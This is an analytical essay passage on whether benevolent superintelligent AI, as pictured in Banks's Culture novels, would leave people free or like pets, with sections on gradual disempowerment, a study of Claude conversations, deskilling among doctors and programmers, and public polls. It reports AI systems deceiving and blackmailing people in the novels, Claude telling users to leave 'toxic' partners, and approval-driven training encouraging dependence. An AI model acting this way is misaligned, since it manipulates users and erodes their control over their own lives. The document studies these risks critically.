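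Amodei may be right about fairness, but the novel is odd evidence for it, since Banks chose to have Gurgeh win. Even within the story, the Culture blackmails Gurgeh into playing and lies to him about why he is there, so the plot hardly shows honest cooperation defeating ruthlessness. Horová (2022), in *The State at Play*, reads the book as a critique of both empire and civilisation, which fits the ending better.

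*The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as calling the Culture series "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning a future after AI has matched human abilities in general. It also quotes him as saying that the series describes how the universe would look once humanity had built AI and was living alongside it. The novels can illustrate the future he hopes for, but they don't make it more likely, and Banks doubted that humanity would reach it.

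Boucher and McAvan argue that the novels make it seem normal to such readers for superintelligent systems to govern on everyone's behalf, and that Special Circumstances offers a flattering model to people who think they may do some harm now for the sake of a wonderful future. The warning is reasonable, though it is hard to know how much a novel has influenced anyone's decisions. An editorial in SFRA Review (2026), a journal of science fiction research, rejects the common view that technology billionaires misunderstand these books. Its author used to believe this, but now thinks the billionaires understand the message and despise it. Both views rest on little more than what the billionaires have said and done in public.

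### Whose story it is

Yudkowsky complains that the Culture's people are not the main characters in their own story. In *Amputation of Destiny* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books. Four children help Aslan defeat a witch, but he could have done it without them, so they are "just along for the ride".

Yudkowsky also has smaller complaints about the Culture. Its people play very difficult games, but the results don't change their lives. If they want something, they ask a Mind instead of working out how to get it. They also don't get any cleverer over four centuries, though he thinks they should be able to grow into Minds themselves.

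Yudkowsky's best argument concerns the Culture's good works. Banks writes in *Consider Phlebas* that the only desire the Culture can't satisfy from within is the wish not to feel useless, and that helping less fortunate civilisations is the sole justification for its easy life. Yudkowsky answers that this work can't give the humans a purpose, because the Minds could do it faster and better alone. The work would also end if the Culture ran out of people to help. He concludes that life in the Culture should be good enough to need no justification, and that someone should change it if it isn't.

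Gurgeh believes his skill matters, and it does, but only because the Minds have built a plan around it. Ziller doesn't need anyone to depend on his music, so people like him might be content under the Minds. But someone who became a doctor to save lives would find the Minds already doing that work.

Yudkowsky asks his readers to imagine the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds around, and to say which world they would prefer. Many people would choose the one without Minds, which shows that the Minds are a drawback, though the Culture might still be worth having. An early commenter on his essay argued that humans need the Minds, because otherwise somebody who wanted power would sooner or later wreck everything. Yudkowsky's imaginary opponent similarly says that you can't remove the Minds and keep everything else. Yudkowsky replies that in this case the Minds are a drawback people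 accept in exchange for the rest, but he doesn't say that it outweighs the benefits.

He would prefer to let existing people become more intelligent gradually and then decide for themselves what kind of galaxy to create. In the meantime, a superintelligence without feelings might protect them, so that they wouldn't have to live alongside greater beings with lives of their own. Another commenter pointed out that among billions of people, someone will want to become a Mind immediately, and then everybody else is living beside a Mind again. Limiting how fast people could become more intelligent would prevent that, but then they wouldn't be free to grow as they liked.

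Most people today have little influence on history either. A nurse in Leeds has one vote among tens of millions and will probably never influence a war or a scientific discovery. But her patients need her, and she would lose that in the Culture. She would still matter to her friends and children, who want her rather than a more capable replacement. Whether that would be enough probably depends on the person.

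### Free citizens or well-kept pets

Some readers in online forums go further and interpret the Culture as a dystopia that its own citizens can't recognise. They argue that the Minds treat people much like pets, giving them plenty of treats and attention but no real influence. They point out that nearly everybody in the novels shares the same easy-going values, which would be strange among thirty trillion people, and suspect that the Minds achieve this through propaganda or by changing people's genes. Banks says that almost everyone in the Culture carries genetic changes, though the ones he lists mostly concern health and pleasure.

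Their most interesting evidence is the birth rate. By custom, each person in the Culture has one child, so the population grows slowly. But suppose one person had four children, each of those had four, and so on, with 50 years between generations. After 23 generations, or 1,150 years, the latest generation alone would have 4²³ people, or about seventy trillion, which is more than twice the population of the Culture. The Culture has lasted about 9,000 years without this happening. These readers conclude that something must be preventing it, most likely the Minds.

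The arithmetic is right, but there are other explanations. Children often reject their parents' plans, especially if they can move to another Orbital and live well there, so a family is unlikely to keep this up for 23 generations. Banks may also not have thought about it. Unlike a gap in the records of a real society, a gap in a novel may have no fact that explains it.

Defenders of the Culture can point to its citizens' freedom. Citizens can leave, alone or with their whole habitat, and they choose their own projects, including some that nobody else sees the point of. In *Look to Windward*, one man has filled a remote region with cable cars because he wanted to. Citizens never go hungry or stay in a job they hate for the money. No pet has anything like this freedom, and few people do today. One forum reader adds that if his life depended on a game of chess, he would rather let Stockfish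 play for him, and that people would do well to leave a war to the Minds for the same reason.

The right to leave is the best of these replies, because it limits how badly the Minds can treat anyone without losing them. But the Minds largely set the terms of leaving. A person who leaves gives up the Culture's technology, and Contact may still interfere with what they do afterwards. The right also helps only if people have somewhere to go. They do in the Culture, which shares its galaxy with many other civilisations, but they might not if a superintelligence controlled the Earth.

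Leaving the Culture doesn't give people any control over what the Minds do next. Someone who disapproves of Special Circumstances can move away or call a vote, but can't vote against a plot they don't know about. Most citizens are benignly dependent on the Minds rather than pets, since the Minds hardly limit their private lives. But on large public questions, they have only as much say as the Minds allow.

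### What a story can establish

The novels can't show that a superintelligence would be kind, because Banks chose to make the Minds kind. He could have written about machines with the same ships and intelligence that kept people in cages, as machines do in other science fiction. The *Terminator* films are no better evidence that AI will attack us. A story can suggest a reason for kindness, such as the Minds' interest in everything new, but the reason has to be true outside the story too.

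A detailed story can also make a future feel more likely than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the following has a 70 per cent chance if the ones before it have happened: AI becomes far more capable than people, it is kind, it leaves people free to run their own lives, and everyone shares in the wealth. The chance of all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. Each detail Banks adds to the Culture could turn out differently, so it makes the whole picture less likely.

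The plots also distort the picture of the Culture. Banks needed conflict, and contented people on Orbitals don't provide much of it, so he mostly wrote about spies, exiles and misfits on the Culture's edges. He says in his essay that Contact is no more typical of the Culture than an armed service is of a peaceful country. Critics who judge the Minds by how they treat Gurgeh are relying on one of the least typical cases, though it does show what the Minds are willing to do.

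Fiction is much better at helping people find out what they want. A question such as "How much control would you give up for comfort?" is hard to answer in the abstract, but it is easier to say whether you would mind being Gurgeh, who had the best years of his life because a machine blackmailed him, or whether you would go on composing after the Hub told you it could do the same. A story can also separate two things that people tend to treat as one. The Culture's citizens have almost complete freedom in their private lives but very little power over public affairs, and a reader who had used the word "freedom" for both has to decide which matters more.

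Musk and Beddoes agree on most of what happens in the books, but he thinks a small amount of agency is enough in a world of such abundance, and she doesn't. Their disagreement is useful because it is about values, so more information about the Minds wouldn't settle it. But people who enjoy the novels may not want the same things as everyone else.

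## Measured reliance on AI today and what people say they want

People already let AI make some of their decisions, and researchers have begun to measure how often they do this and what happens to them when they do. These measurements are relevant to whether people could lose control without any AI taking it from them.

### Losing control without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments, companies and other institutions serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company needs staff, so people can bargain, strike or refuse to cooperate.

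AI could remove companies' and governments' need for people. A company whose work is all done by AI doesn't have to worry about staff leaving. A government that taxes AI companies and uses AI to keep order has less reason to care what its citizens think. Voting and shopping would then give people less influence too, since a government can more safely ignore voters it doesn't need and people without wages buy less.

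AI would also be better than people at pursuing whatever an institution already rewards, even if that harms people. An employee of a gambling company might feel uneasy about a customer who is ruining himself and quietly stop sending him offers, but an AI told to maximise revenue might keep sending them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area would make it harder to resist losses in others. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and AI that produces most news and entertainment could persuade people that the change is good. People might eventually be unable to influence anything important, or even to secure what they need to live, without any AI having planned or sought this.

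The closest historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxes. Their governments often pay little attention to what citizens want. Norway is an exception, because it was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and its army, so it doesn't show what would happen to a state that didn't need its citizens.

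People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose people start with all the income, and then the economy grows a hundredfold while their total income doubles. They would then have 2 per cent of all income. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if people can no longer meet their own needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and electricity.

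They compare people at the end of this process to cattle on an industrial farm. This fits the argument better than comparing people to pets, because a pet has an owner who is fond of it, and nobody in this process has to be fond of them.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that people would own the AI. They could live on shares and pensions, with AI advisers investing for them, or on taxes that the state collects from AI companies. Defenders of the argument reply that living this way makes people more dependent on the state. A pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing, because he can't fall back on a wage as a worker who loses her savings can. Owning something in name also doesn't guarantee control over it, just as the King has no say in how the British government spends the taxes it collects in his name.

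The example of the King also supports the opposing view. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before British kings accepted their present role, so royal power didn't slip away unnoticed. If people fought as hard to keep their own power, the end of human control might look more like an ordinary takeover.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might make better decisions for them. Those decisions could well improve people's welfare, but that wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to domination even by a kind ruler.

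The same critic asks why people couldn't deal with these problems as they appear. If AI advisers are honest and competent, they will warn people that they are losing influence, and people can change course. The usual reply is that good advice isn't always enough. Scientists have warned governments about climate change for decades, yet governments have done less than the warnings call for, partly because each country pays for its own emissions cuts while every country benefits. A government that kept people in charge of its economy might similarly fall behind those that didn't. This supports Großmann's claim that aligning each AI isn't sufficient, but it shows only that people may fail to act in time. Countries have also acted together successfully, as when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

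*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in these accounts and points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument requires AI that can replace people in most work, but not endless progress, and the last two years give little reason to expect progress to stop soon.

### What people ask Claude to decide

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, an early sign might be that people who work with AI make choices that don't reflect their own values. Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026).

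They count a person as disempowered if their beliefs become less accurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might tell her that the forest is scrubland, press her to put jobs before wildlife, or draft a public comment that doesn't express her view. Any of these could lead her to do something she later regrets.

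The researchers couldn't see what users really valued or what they did afterwards, so they mostly measured whether a conversation could disempower someone. One Claude model removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the potential for it in the rest from "none" to "severe". The rates for severe cases come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

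| What the AI might distort | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions in different parts of life to the AI | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. A severe rate of 1 in 1,300 would still mean about 76,000 cases a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations.

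Anthropic was studying its own product, so it had an interest in finding few problems. Sharma and McCain worked there, Claude rated its own conversations, and outsiders can't check the ratings because the conversations are private. But the other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they may have been inclined to find more problems. All four published their instructions to the rating model, which lets other companies repeat the study.

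The rates are also less certain than they look. More than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one level of people's, but this measure counts a conversation as agreement even if Claude rated it "severe" and a person rated it "moderate". For beliefs, moderate cases were about five times as common as severe ones. If Claude had wrongly raised one in ten moderate cases to severe, those errors would make up more than half of the severe total. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise.

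We also don't know how many people are affected, because the study didn't track users across conversations. A few people probably encounter severe distortion of their beliefs constantly, while most never do. If it were spread evenly, someone who had two conversations a day would encounter it about once every 21 months.

The problem was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, the most common use. In some conversations about relationships, Claude told users that a partner was "toxic" or that they must leave. The philosopher John Gray argues in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it* that conflicts of values are not technical problems that a more intelligent machine could solve. An AI may know better than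 a user which medicines are dangerous together, but there is no similar reason to trust its judgement on whether she should forgive her husband.

Users mostly asked for these verdicts, with questions like "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?", and seldom objected to the answers. The most dependent users asked about nearly everything, including whether to shower or eat first. A few called Claude "Master" and themselves its servant or dog, though some of this was role play. Many more treated Claude as an expert or mentor.

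### How users rated the exchanges

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true for each of the three kinds of disempowerment.

Thumbs-up ratings fell below average in conversations where users seemed to have sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But users who had come to believe something false, and seemed to have acted on it, still rated their conversations favourably, which makes sense because they didn't know it was false.

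In the main sample, Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. They found no such signs for value judgements. These figures are probably underestimates, because a person who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

A company that trains an AI to win approval could therefore make this problem worse. To test this, the researchers ran a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to tempt Claude into making people's decisions for them. Choosing the highest-scoring answers made little difference to how often Claude made those decisions. Users' own ratings would suggest a worse result, but this part of training still did little to correct the problem.

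Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The study can't separate these explanations, so it isn't good evidence that any particular person became more dependent.

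All these people could have closed the page and asked a friend. The study measures how readily they let an AI make decisions they are free to make themselves. Maria doesn't have that freedom, since her AI won't let her have a second child. Still, the high ratings suggest that many people wouldn't feel they had lost anything when they first began to lose control.

### Losing a skill

Sharma and colleagues don't count losing a skill as disempowerment in itself. Hardly anyone can navigate by the stars now, but people with satellite navigation still get where they want to go. A lost skill matters more when people need it to judge whether a machine is right or to manage without one.

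The best-studied case is doctors who perform colonoscopies. They use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and an AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. An important measure of their skill is how often they find at least one adenoma, a growth that may become cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres began using it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

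If AI caused the fall, three months were enough to make experienced doctors miss about a fifth of the cases they would otherwise have found. But doctors weren't randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so the patients in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas, or something else may have changed with the season.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

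| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken doctors' unaided performance only while they are using it regularly. Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes move around the screen less when AI is helping, a change they could presumably reverse.

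The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to roughly 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors had about a year and a half more practice by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden some damage. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

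An experiment published in January 2026 gives stronger evidence about learning. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to use an unfamiliar software library, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight after the task, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Participants who asked the AI to explain things tended to do better than those who just had it write the code. This work also came from Anthropic, but the result runs against the company's commercial interest. The quiz doesn't show how much either group would remember a year later.

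Each of these experiments tests a single skill by taking the AI away and seeing how people manage. Under benign dependence, nobody would run such a test, so people might not notice a gradual loss of skill until the AI failed or withdrew its help.

### What people say they want

Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, published the first 14,866 responses to a public survey about the futures described in *Life 3.0*. Respondents could say whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it and which of the book's twelve scenarios they preferred. Anyone could take part, and the Future of Life Institute advertised the survey alongside the book, so it probably attracted people who already cared about the subject. The large sample doesn't correct for that bias.

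Its questions also leave a lot unspecified. One was whether people wanted "general intelligence far beyond human level", with no mention of whether it would obey them. Respondents could interpret this differently, since one might imagine an AI that cures cancer and another an AI that keeps humans like zoo animals.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a national poll of American adults together with a call to prohibit superintelligence. Five per cent supported what the institute called the status quo of unregulated development, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

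A national poll is much better evidence of public opinion than a survey that people choose to join, but this one comes from a campaign, and its wording could sway the answers. "Unregulated" makes the status quo sound reckless, and few people would say they want something dangerous before it is safe. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently by subtracting the 5 per cent from 100. His figure therefore includes people who had no opinion and people who would be happy with a race under a few rules.

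The 64 per cent also didn't have to say what should convince the scientists. Some may want something close to a formal guarantee, a condition that might rule out superintelligence for good, while others would accept the kind of testing that makes them willing to fly.

The Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on AI, surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Yet nearly three-quarters would let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks. About two-thirds said it should play no part in judging whether two people could fall in love.

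That last answer seems inconsistent with the behavior of Claude's users, who most often let it decide for them about relationships. The people who gave that answer may not be the same people who use Claude this way, and asking for advice about a partner isn't the same as letting a machine choose one. But it would also be normal for someone to disapprove of relying on AI for such things and still do it after an argument.

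Neither poll described the pet outcome and asked whether people would accept it. Their answers would depend heavily on whether the question mentioned the benefits or the loss of control first. Many people would probably accept an AI that would cure their children's illnesses and reject one that could never be switched off, even if both descriptions were of the same AI.
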